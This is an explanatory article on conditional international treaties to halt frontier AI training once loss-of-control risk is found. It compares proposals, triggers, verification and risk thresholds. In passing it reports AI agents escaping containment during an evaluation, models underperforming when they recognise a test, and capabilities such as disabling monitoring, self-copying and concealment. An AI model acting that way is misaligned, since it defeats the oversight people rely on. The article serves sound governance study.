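# Conditional AI safety treaties: agreements to halt frontier training once loss-of-control risk is found

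## What a conditional AI safety treaty is

A conditional AI safety treaty is an agreement that states sign now but that requires them to halt dangerous AI training only if a named authority finds that loss of human control is near. Until then, companies can train as before, and the finding may never come. The best-known version comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that proposed it in an essay for TIME after the 2024 US presidential election. Under this version, government AI safety institutes would make the finding. The Observatory says many people find a worldwide pause today politically unpalatable because the missing steps to human-level AI may take a long time. But a single breakthrough could also cut that time to a few months, so the Observatory wants the rules in place beforehand.

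### Frontier training and loss of control

To train an AI model, software runs it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Frontier training* is the training of the most capable general-purpose models. It includes later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to success.

Developers and regulators measure training computation in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk". A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review written largely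 at the Observatory, found proposed international thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The review treats computation as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This episode does not meet the definition because people stopped the agents. But the UN's panel of AI scientists sees it as an unusually clear real-world warning of how people could lose control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

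One argument for expecting worse is that companies now use AI to build their next models. In November 2026, the directors of the British institute that tests AI wrote to their prime minister about where this may lead, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to a summary by the business outlet Inc. Russia, they argue that if models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss can then shape the next generation of models. This can happen well before AI builds its successors with no human involved (*recursive self-improvement*). The directors also see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns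 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

They acknowledge how little they know. Shortages of computing power and fresh data could slow progress, as could the models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the letter's figures are the developers' own estimates. Some scientists reject the worry altogether. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared it to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", but that was well before the incidents of 2026.

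### Institutes and treaties

An *AI safety institute* (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name. The British one dates from 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU have similar bodies. China had no official national one when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, but five Chinese institutions together covered similar functions. A conditional treaty would tie testing to the separate job of ordering developers to stop training.

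A treaty binds a state once the treaty has entered into force and the state has formally consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it (confirming the signature, often after a vote in parliament). A state that then breaks its promise to the other parties breaches international law. No international police force can make it comply, but the other parties can protest, retaliate, stop meeting their own obligations, or go to a court if both sides have accepted one. A treaty binds states, not companies, so if the United States agreed to halt training, OpenAI would be bound only through an American law or order. *Soft law*, meaning resolutions, codes of conduct and voluntary standards, creates no legal duty, and some researchers prefer it because negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow.

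### The five parts, and an invented example

A conditional treaty needs a *trigger*, the condition that activates the duty to halt. This could be a result on a test of dangerous capabilities or a judgement that risk has passed some limit. The treaty also needs a *deciding authority*, the body that settles whether the condition has been met. Without one, each state judges for itself, and a state whose companies are ahead has a strong incentive to judge leniently.

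The treaty also needs a duty to halt that specifies which training stops, where and how soon. Before the finding, this duty is a *dormant obligation*, meaning the state has legally accepted it but it is not yet active. The parties need some way to check compliance, such as reports from chip sellers and cloud providers, monitoring of energy use, and inspections.

The remaining part is a *release condition*, which sets out what developers must show before halted training may resume. Without one, a halt either becomes a permanent ban or ends whenever politicians tire of it. The essay in TIME suggests letting a developer build a more general model after showing a regulator that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which it calls the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser American goal for reactor core damage,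 one in 10,000 a year. Developers would present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set limit. It is unclear how anyone would measure so small a risk, since the same review describes the testing of AI models as an immature science.

Suppose three states, Arden, Belmar and Corin, sign such a treaty in March 2027. Its trigger is a joint test in which a model has to copy itself onto outside computers and keep running while its operators try to shut it down. The trigger is met if the model succeeds in at least three of ten trials, which the three national institutes decide by majority vote. When the treaty enters into force in January 2028, no training run stops, but inspectors begin visiting data centres.

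In September 2029, Belmar's institute tests a new model and counts four successes. The other two institutes repeat the trials, and the panel votes two to one that the condition holds. All three governments now have fourteen days to stop every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in their territory. That includes runs in Arden and Corin at companies whose own models showed no such successes. Smaller runs continue. A halted developer may resume once the panel accepts its safety case.

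The treaty could fail in several ways. If the model had recognised the test and underperformed, there would have been a *missed alarm*, in which the trigger does not fire despite real danger. If the test had counted harmless behaviour as success, the three states would have stopped their industries over a *false alarm*. Corin, which lost the vote, might also *renege*, or fail to halt when required. It could withdraw lawfully, keep training in open breach, or move the work to a hidden site.

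### Bans, licences, red lines and company promises

Almost any rule can be written with an "if" (if you drive in town, keep below the limit), so the word "conditional" does little to distinguish these treaties from others. A more useful test is whether anyone could break the rule on the day it takes effect. If a duty to halt training is dormant until loss-of-control risk is found, nobody can break it before then, however much they train.

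An *unconditional halt* is a ban or pause that applies from the day the agreement enters into force. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a treaty that would pause development worldwide. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) now, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban and a conditional treaty may eventually forbid the same training, but they differ in what they allow while nobody knows how dangerous that training is. A ban stops it until there is evidence of safety, while a conditional treaty lets it continue until there is evidence of danger. This is the main disagreement between the two camps, and it depends on how likely it is that evidence of danger will be missed and how much harm would follow.

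A *standing licence system* regulates each developer separately. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a scheme, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, that would require firms to hold a licence to train above a compute threshold. Cloud providers could then turn away firms without one. A firm that trained above the threshold without a licence would break the rule immediately. Refusing a licence stops only that applicant, whereas the finding in the invented example stopped everyone.

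A red line forbids a behaviour at all times. According to the US Treasury secretary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Such a rule needs no finding of risk and no condition for lifting it, and it does not restrict training. Writers also speak of "red-line capabilities", but these are triggers, meaning abilities that should prompt some measure once a model has them.

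A conditional treaty most resembles a company's own *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. The Observatory says it built on this idea, which it takes from a 2024 policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The logic is the same, but the company makes the promise, judges whether the condition is met, and can rewrite the promise later. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, claims in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading companies set such thresholds and shift them for fear of losing their competitive advantage.

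Companies also complain that pausing alone puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that also slow its rivals, but the problem is real, and a treaty that stops everyone at once is one way to address it.

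### Audits today, a halt only after a bad one

Scholefield and colleagues propose roughly this kind of treaty, which requires audits of large models from the first day and a halt only after an audit goes badly. The first-day test has to be applied to each clause separately. The audit duty is active because a state could skip an audit on day one, while the duty to halt is dormant because a state cannot break it until there is a bad result. The treaty as a whole is conditional if the halt is its main duty and the audits exist to determine whether to trigger it. Some mixture of active and dormant duties is probably unavoidable, because without any active duties the deciding authority would have no basis for a finding.

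Under a conditional treaty, training continues while the auditors have yet to reach a view. A small change of wording can make training wait for their approval, which turns the treaty into a licence system. The 2025 paper has elements of both. It calls for institutes to "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests a licence, but it ties the pause to a finding that the model does pose such a risk.

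The proposals also differ in how much training they halt. In the paper, a bad finding pauses only the model concerned, so a competitor using the same methods could continue until its own audit. In the earlier TIME essay, getting too close to loss of control halts any potentially unsafe training within the signatories' borders.

### Three open questions, and no signatures

The value of such a treaty depends on three questions. The first is who decides that loss of control is near, when the evidence is technical, partly secret and damaging to whoever it counts against. The second is whether states would accept a duty that demands little of them today more easily than a ban, or would foresee the later burden and object to it now. The third is whether the halt would take effect in time, given that the last stretch of development could take only months.

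A search of the news up to early December 2026 found no state that has signed a conditional AI safety treaty. The Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024 was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Six American companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments.

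The plan closest in subject is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK wants the G20 to agree to during the UK's 2027 presidency of the group. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, none of which is a duty to halt: human ability to step in, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good.

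Any conditional treaty would need the United States and China, as the Observatory insists. In September 2026, US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). No written statement after the talks included the Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

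## The Existential Risk Observatory's proposal and others like it

Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, argued for a pause before he argued for a conditional treaty. His TIME author page, *Otto Barten*, lists a July 2023 essay that called an AI pause humanity's best bet for preventing extinction, and a May 2024 essay on how to carry one out. The treaty essay followed on 15 November 2024. In a podcast interview the next spring, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he said he still supported the campaigners for an immediate pause. But he said he would find it hard to pause AI himself if he had the power, because AI had probably not reached a dangerous level and there was a big economic reason to continue.

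His case for a treaty begins with doubts about *alignment*, the effort to make AI act according to human values. The essay in TIME gives three: alignment research moves more slowly than AI itself, nobody has settled which values to use, and one friendly AI does not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. The third doubt best explains why he wants a treaty, since even if one company made its model safe, everyone would still be exposed to its rivals' models. A reply posted under the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the 2025 announcement of the longer paper, goes further, arguing that if regulation kept anyone from building unsafe systems, the world would need neither alignment nor defences that could beat a hostile AI, though this would require the treaty to catch every unsafe project.

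In the interview, Barten describes the treaty as a combination of two existing ideas. One is the campaigners' treaty, under which states agree not to develop dangerous AI at all. The other is the *responsible scaling policy*, a company's plan to test its models and hold back any that come close to a dangerous capability. The conditional treaty would make this kind of testing part of a binding agreement between states.

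The essay didn't specify how close to loss of control AI could get before training had to stop. When Barten, posting as Otto, shared a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, 2024), one reader called it clickbait to promise a solution and leave its crucial details to institutes. Barten changed the title and agreed that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

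### The provisions of the 2025 paper

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed many of the missing mechanisms but did not answer that question. Their treaty would ideally cover public and private developers, and civilian and military models. They list its provisions but do not draft the treaty text.

The first provision is a compute threshold, but the paper gives no number. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. Researchers disagree on whether to count only a model's initial training, or also its later training and the computation it uses when running. This matters because if only initial training counted, a developer could stay below the threshold and do much of the work afterwards.

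Several other plans would let a joint international laboratory train models that are off limits to everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption, which is consistent with their concern about loss of control, because a model that escapes from an international laboratory is no safer than one that escapes from a company.

The institutes or other public bodies would also audit each model above the threshold, including by *red-teaming* it, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The auditors would see some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its outputs. With the fullest access, they could examine its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train it further themselves. The tests would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve. A test just before release would be too late if the finished model could already escape from its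 developer's computers.

If the institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, states must ensure that its development pauses. The institutes may also ask developers for safety cases showing that risks are below set levels.

Security and governance audits cover the developer rather than the model, and accredited private firms could carry them out. A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal a model's weights or code, since thieves could remove its safeguards by training it further. A governance audit examines how a company manages risk and whether it has a *safety culture*, a nuclear industry term for treating safety as the overriding priority. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff, and AI auditors could use similar methods.

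Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to verify who their customers are and report how much computation each one uses. They would have to do this only "to the best of their ability", a fairly weak requirement. The reports would show which customers are approaching the threshold, but no outside provider would report on a company that trains in its own data centres.

The provision on verification partly fills that gap. Authorities would trace chips through customs records, financial data and sales reports. They would look for data centres by satellite and by energy use. Inspectors would visit sites routinely or when another state suspects cheating. Devices built into chips could also report where the chips are and what they are doing, but need more research. The paper ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections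 and chip-based devices.

This ranking is awkward for a treaty that pauses individual models. Customs records show where chips went, and energy monitoring shows that the chips are running, but neither shows which model they are training. If a company paused one model and moved its chips to another, the data centre could look the same from outside. Confirming the pause would require the methods lower on the list.

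Finally, states are responsible for enforcing the provisions, including any pause. The paper's abstract describes institutes "with authority to pause development", but under the provisions the institutes judge whether a model is too dangerous and states impose the pause. An institute could therefore stop a company only if domestic law gave it that power. The provisions also set no deadline for a state to act and no fixed test for resuming development. They include no voting rule for the institutes either, so if the British institute judged an American model too dangerous and the American institute disagreed, it would be unclear whose judgement counted.

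### From loss of control to any unacceptable risk

The paper replaces the essay's general halt with audits that can pause individual models. It also widens the grounds for stopping. A model could fail its audit because of loss-of-control risk, some other malfunction, or malicious use, such as a cyberattack or help with building weapons.

Including misuse could trigger a halt much sooner. A model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon may still be fully under its operators' control. Such a model would not count as close to loss of control under the essay's treaty, but it could fail its audit under the paper's treaty and have to be halted.

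Pausing training is also a more natural response to loss of control than to misuse, unless security is so weak that someone could steal the unfinished model. A developer can often reduce misuse by restricting who may use a model, without stopping its training. Such restrictions do less against a model that evades control inside the company before anyone outside has used it.

The Observatory's announcement of the paper describes the earlier essay as a proposal to pause AI when its risks, "including loss of control", become unacceptable. This is closer to the paper's wording than to the essay's, whose duty to halt mentions only loss of control. A government that signed because it considered loss of control unlikely would accept a much bigger obligation under the paper's version.

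In the May 2025 interview, Barten gave a third version, in which states would pause the training of dangerous models if a network of institutes found capabilities too close to a major threat and alignment had "not been conclusively solved". The second condition would let developers continue once alignment was conclusively solved, but this is hard to reconcile with his essay, which doubted that even successful alignment would remove the danger. It also does little to address misuse, since a model that faithfully serves its user may serve a criminal.

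He left some of the design open, including whether a network of national institutes or a single global organisation should decide. He also planned to develop the treaty further and promote it around the AI summit in India. The Observatory's announcement named two possible research projects. One would cover broader harms such as mass unemployment, perhaps through a separate framework convention (a broad treaty that leaves details to later agreements). The other would study whether defences against hostile AI can keep up with attacks. The announcement also said the Observatory was short of money. As of August 2026, Barten's page at TIME listed nothing newer than the treaty essay, and a few searches up to early December found no later treaty text from the Observatory, though one may exist.

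### A limit of one in 50,000 a year

The essay suggests limiting loss-of-control risk to 0.002% a year, which is five times stricter than the nuclear reactor goal cited in the paper. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one core-damage event in 10,000 years of reactor operation, or 0.01% a year. The paper cites this goal only as an example of a quantified limit and does not set one for AI.

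Either limit sounds tiny, but it applies to each system every year. Ten systems running for fifty years add up to 500 system-years. If each has an independent 0.002% chance of loss of control every year, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − 0.00002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

The same calculation with other numbers gives these results:

| Systems running for 50 years | Limit of 1 in 50,000 a year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 a year |
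|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |

Under a per-system limit, the total risk therefore depends on how many systems the world runs, and neither text caps that number. The calculation assumes that systems fail independently and that their risk stays constant. If they share a design and tend to fail together, the chance of at least one failure is lower. If each generation is harder to control than the last, the total could stay this low only if every new system also met the limit.

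The nuclear comparison also involves two very different accidents. A reactor can suffer core damage while its containment building keeps most of the radioactive material inside. Loss of control, as defined here, is irreversible, and Barten fears it could lead to human extinction. If every loss of control killed all eight billion people, a one-in-50,000 chance would mean 160,000 expected deaths per system per year. If only one in a hundred did, it would mean 1,600. Someone who takes the extinction argument seriously has good reason to want a much stricter limit than the one for reactors.

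On the other hand, the limit is much lower than the risk Barten believes the world already faces. In the interview he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly one-in-ten existential risk from AI over the next hundred years, and calls it probably realistic. Spread evenly over the century, that is about one in 950 a year, or about fifty times the essay's limit for a single system.

Governments do plan for risks this small. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks it rates below one in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), and a single system at the essay's limit would pose twice that risk. But the assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and a government that looks no further ahead may see little reason to negotiate a treaty for a later danger.

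### Related proposals

Barten built on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors that was first posted in 2023 and later published in *Science*. It asks companies to make if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, to cover the time until regulation is complete. It separately asks governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable AI in response to worrying capabilities, until adequate protections exist. Barten took the term "if-then commitments" from the request to companies, but his treaty is closer to the request to governments. His main addition is that governments would be obligated to one another to carry out the halt.

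If-then commitments have since become a key part of companies' safety plans, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the report's example, if a company finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it must strengthen security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. This commitment has the same conditional form as the Observatory's treaty but requires far less, because none of these measures stops training.

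*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests that, as a step towards a treaty, states harmonise, verify and enforce the promises developers have already made. It favours if-then rules because they fix who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when they will need to. This step might be quicker than negotiating new rules, but governments would start from whatever thresholds and measures the companies had chosen.

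Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023, a scheme for developers rather than states. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the proposals that use tests to decide whether a model may go further. Its tests are for dangerous capabilities, which may include deception, AI development and *self-proliferation* (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). Coordination between developers addresses a weakness of the 2025 treaty, which pauses one model while competitors carry on. Without legal backing, though, the scheme could not stop a developer from leaving.

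*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated rules. Higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards, and very high-risk AI would be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody would be allowed to develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures. A core group of states could adopt the scheme first, but it is meant to apply everywhere eventually.

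Another proposal could include a council to make the main political decisions and a separate commission to give scientific advice. The Observatory would leave the finding that triggers a halt to technical institutes. A council might have more authority to impose an expensive halt, but governments with leading AI companies could bargain over the evidence in it. Institutes are further from that bargaining, although they belong to governments too.

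Two other proposals don't depend on a finding that loss of control is near. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes an international agreement on clear, verifiable limits that would hold all developers of advanced AI to shared thresholds. PauseAI argues that its pause has to be worldwide because no country or company can be expected to stop for long while its competitors continue. Barten makes the same argument about coordination, but critics fear that waiting for evidence of danger, as he proposes, would let developers keep racing until they are close to losing control.

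| Proposal | What sets off the halt or restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in TIME | AI gets too close to loss of control | AI safety institutes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A model poses an unacceptable risk, including from misuse | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing the pause |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, request to companies | A company's model has a red-line capability | The company, under independent scrutiny |
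| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, request to governments | Worrying capabilities in exceptionally capable AI | Governments |
| Alaga and Schuett | Tests find dangerous capabilities | Developers acting together |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | AI poses an extreme risk to humanity | A political council with scientific advice |
| PauseAI | Nothing further; the pause comes with the treaty | The states that agree to it |

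By 2026, leading companies were making related proposals. In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow down AI development, which is weaker than a conditional duty because someone must still choose to use it after the evidence arrives. In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects experts' assessments of the companies' new commitments. Embedded evaluators could gather much of the evidence a conditional treaty needs, but a company can let them in without agreeing to stop training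 if they find something alarming.

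## Defining the trigger

Barten's essay left open when training should stop. Any answer is difficult because, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, people can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to restore control. A treaty therefore has to use an earlier, observable proxy for the danger as its trigger.

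Negotiators could base the trigger on the amount of training computation, a dangerous capability, the automation of AI research, a serious incident, an expert estimate of the risk, or a developer's failure to show that its model is safe. The draft clauses below are illustrations with invented numbers. In all but the last, "the halt" means every party stops all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP within fourteen days, as in the invented treaty between Arden, Belmar and Corin.

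### Compute, capability and automation

> The halt begins when a developer in any party's territory starts a training run that will use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, counting later rounds of reinforcement learning.

Unlike a cap on compute, developers can lawfully cross this threshold, but doing so starts the halt for everyone. Inspectors would calculate the most computation a site could have performed from its chips, electricity use and elapsed time. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors who knew about the site would have months of warning.

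A developer could avoid a training-compute threshold by stopping just short of it or by registering one project as several smaller ones. It could also train a smaller model and let it use more computation when answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this technique, *inference-time scaling*, may weaken such thresholds. A country that had fallen behind might start a huge, otherwise pointless training run to trigger the halt and stop its rivals.

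Computation is also a poor guide to danger. More of it has tended to produce more capable models, but this isn't guaranteed, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. If that amount halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 would need 1.25 × 10²⁶ in 2030. A threshold set well below the dangerous amount in 2027 could therefore be above it by 2030. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to revise thresholds at least once a year, and some as often as every couple of months.

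A capability trigger is closer to the danger:

> The halt begins when, in at least 30 of 100 trials, a model disables the monitoring of its test environment, copies itself to a computer outside that environment, and keeps running for 72 hours while its operators try to stop it.

The clause requires several abilities at once because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would probably require several in combination. The report adds that experts do not agree on which combination, or what level of each ability, would be enough.

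The number of trials also affects how often a model meets the trigger by chance. The hypothetical treaty's trigger was three successes in ten trials. A model with a true success rate of one in five would have at least three successes in about 32% of ten-trial tests, but at least 30 successes in only about 1% of 100-trial tests.

Developers could game this trigger by submitting a weaker version of the model. According to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, companies generally don't test versions trained to reveal a model's full ability at one dangerous task. Only OpenAI has committed to doing so, and there is limited evidence that it has followed through. The treaty should therefore let testers do this training themselves. A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

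A trigger based on a dangerous ability takes effect before the danger arises if the ability appears in the laboratory first. But loss of control also requires that the model tend to use the ability against people's wishes and be deployed in a way that lets it do so. A capable model that behaves well and is securely contained could therefore set off a false alarm.

The third trigger concerns how the next models are made:

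> The halt begins when AI systems do more than half of any developer's AI research without a person directing the work. The share is measured in the hours skilled staff would have needed to do it.

Several companies' safety plans, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, already cover automated AI research. The evidence would come from task logs, code records and interviews, and the company would hold nearly all of it. To avoid the trigger, it could relabel research as routine engineering, or have an employee approve every step without reading it. The measure is also hard to apply because AI systems will do work that no one would have attempted by hand, and estimating how many hours it would have taken people is guesswork.

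A trigger based on how much AI research is automated would probably come early, but it measures how fast the danger could arrive rather than how close it is. One company could automate most of its research under tight control, while another with much less automation could train a model it can't control.

### Incidents and expert estimates

> The halt begins when an AI system leaves the environment its operators authorised, conceals its actions from them, and keeps running for more than 24 hours after they try to stop it.

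An incident is easier to explain to voters than a test score. Scholefield and colleagues recommend incident reporting partly because people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. But this trigger is met only after operators have temporarily lost control. It comes before permanent loss of control only if people can stop the first serious incident, as they did after the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026.

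Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, try to provide earlier warning by adapting a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Their warning scale runs from 0 to 5:

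| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
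| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work |

They warn that the systems may already be in use at scale by level 4, which makes level 3 the latest sensible point for a halt. They do not say which level the world has reached.

The scale would need much tighter definitions before it could bind states. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI programming tools as pursuit of the wrong goal, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. A treaty that counted insecure code could stop the industry over ordinary bugs. Companies could also exploit vague definitions to avoid or delay a halt, by calling a real incident a configuration error or reporting it late.

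A treaty could instead ask experts for the risk directly:

The halt begins when a panel of fifteen experts gives a median estimate of more than 1% for the probability of loss of control within twelve months if training continues.

The words "if training continues" are necessary. Without them, an expert who trusted the treaty to stop training in time would give a low estimate of the risk, which could prevent the halt.

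The panel could consider all the evidence behind the other triggers, but the parties would be acting on opinions. Governments could appoint members whose views they already knew, and a member who wanted a halt could exaggerate the risk. Using the median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but the result would still depend on who sits on the panel, since some experts consider loss of control implausible and others think it could end in human extinction. The panel's estimate could trigger a halt well before the danger, or too late if the panel is complacent.

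AI companies rarely set limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, without stating the likelihood and severity of harm, although recent work proposes numerical risk tiers. A company can also score its risks without defining a trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scores risks out of 64 before and after safeguards, and suggests that it add limits on the remaining risk.

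### A missing safety case

> No developer may begin or continue a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP until the deciding authority has accepted a safety case showing that the risk of loss of control is below 0.002% a year.

This clause reverses the burden of proof in the first five triggers, which let training continue until someone shows danger. Here the developer has to show safety before training can proceed. Since that duty applies from the first day, the treaty is hardly dormant, and for large runs it is a standing licence system.

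The clause takes effect before the danger arises, but it also stops harmless training. The parties see only a file of evidence and the authority's verdict on it. The developer chooses most of that evidence and may omit hazards it can't rule out. The authority could also abuse its position, for instance by accepting weak evidence from a national champion and rejecting similar evidence from a foreign rival.

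One problem with making others prove danger is that, as the researcher Luca Righetti argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), a model that fails a capability test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If a trial shows that an AI model helps people with biology tasks in a laboratory, a sceptic can reply that most terrorists have no proper laboratory and would still have to obtain materials and plan an attack. As models pass the older tests, companies move on to harder ones.

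Under a treaty, each alarm could lead to a dispute and a new test instead of a halt, and this could go on for years. Righetti suggests starting with a result that would clearly persuade officials and the public, such as one from a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Researchers would then work backwards to a test that is practical and still convincing.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil took the opposite position in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, they would prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet, and suggest that regulators may have to settle for broader risk assessments. Existing tests wouldn't provide the affirmative evidence, since Britain's institute has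 said they can't certify a system as safe.

Righetti's trial has no full equivalent for loss of control, because a decisive experiment would have to cause the disaster. Miotti and Wasil's proof of safety needs science that doesn't currently exist. In most cases the evidence will therefore be inconclusive, and the outcome will depend on who bears the burden of proof. Training will continue if the authority must prove danger and stop if the developer must prove safety.

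The reassuring half of Righetti's argument, that a model which fails is probably safe, may also become less useful. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicts that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". These are arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Once a model can, its developer has to show that safeguards would stop it.

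A compromise is to shift the burden of proof in stages. Once a capability test finds a warning sign, the developer must show safety before it can continue. OpenAI's safety plan worked roughly this way when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described it in February. Reaching the plan's "Critical" level would halt further development until safeguards met a set standard. The first stage need not require proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, several companies strengthened their safeguards because they couldn't rule this out. A treaty that used "cannot rule out" as its first stage would stay dormant for a while, but probably not for long.

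### How likely the danger must be

Whoever has the burden of proof, the parties still have to decide how much risk justifies a halt. This depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let *p* be the probability that loss of control will follow if training continues, *C* the harm from a needless halt, and *L* how much worse a missed alarm would be than halting in time.

Halting is a mistake if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing is a mistake if there is danger, so its expected cost is *pL*. Halting is better when

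*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a needless halt costs $1 trillion and a missed alarm has a net loss of $99 trillion. The threshold for halting is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At an estimated probability of 2%, continuing has an expected cost of $1.98 trillion and halting $0.98 trillion, so the parties should halt.

| Net loss from a missed alarm (*L*) | Halt when the probability exceeds |
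|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of a needless halt | 50% |
| 19 times as large | 5% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 49,999 times as large | 0.002% |

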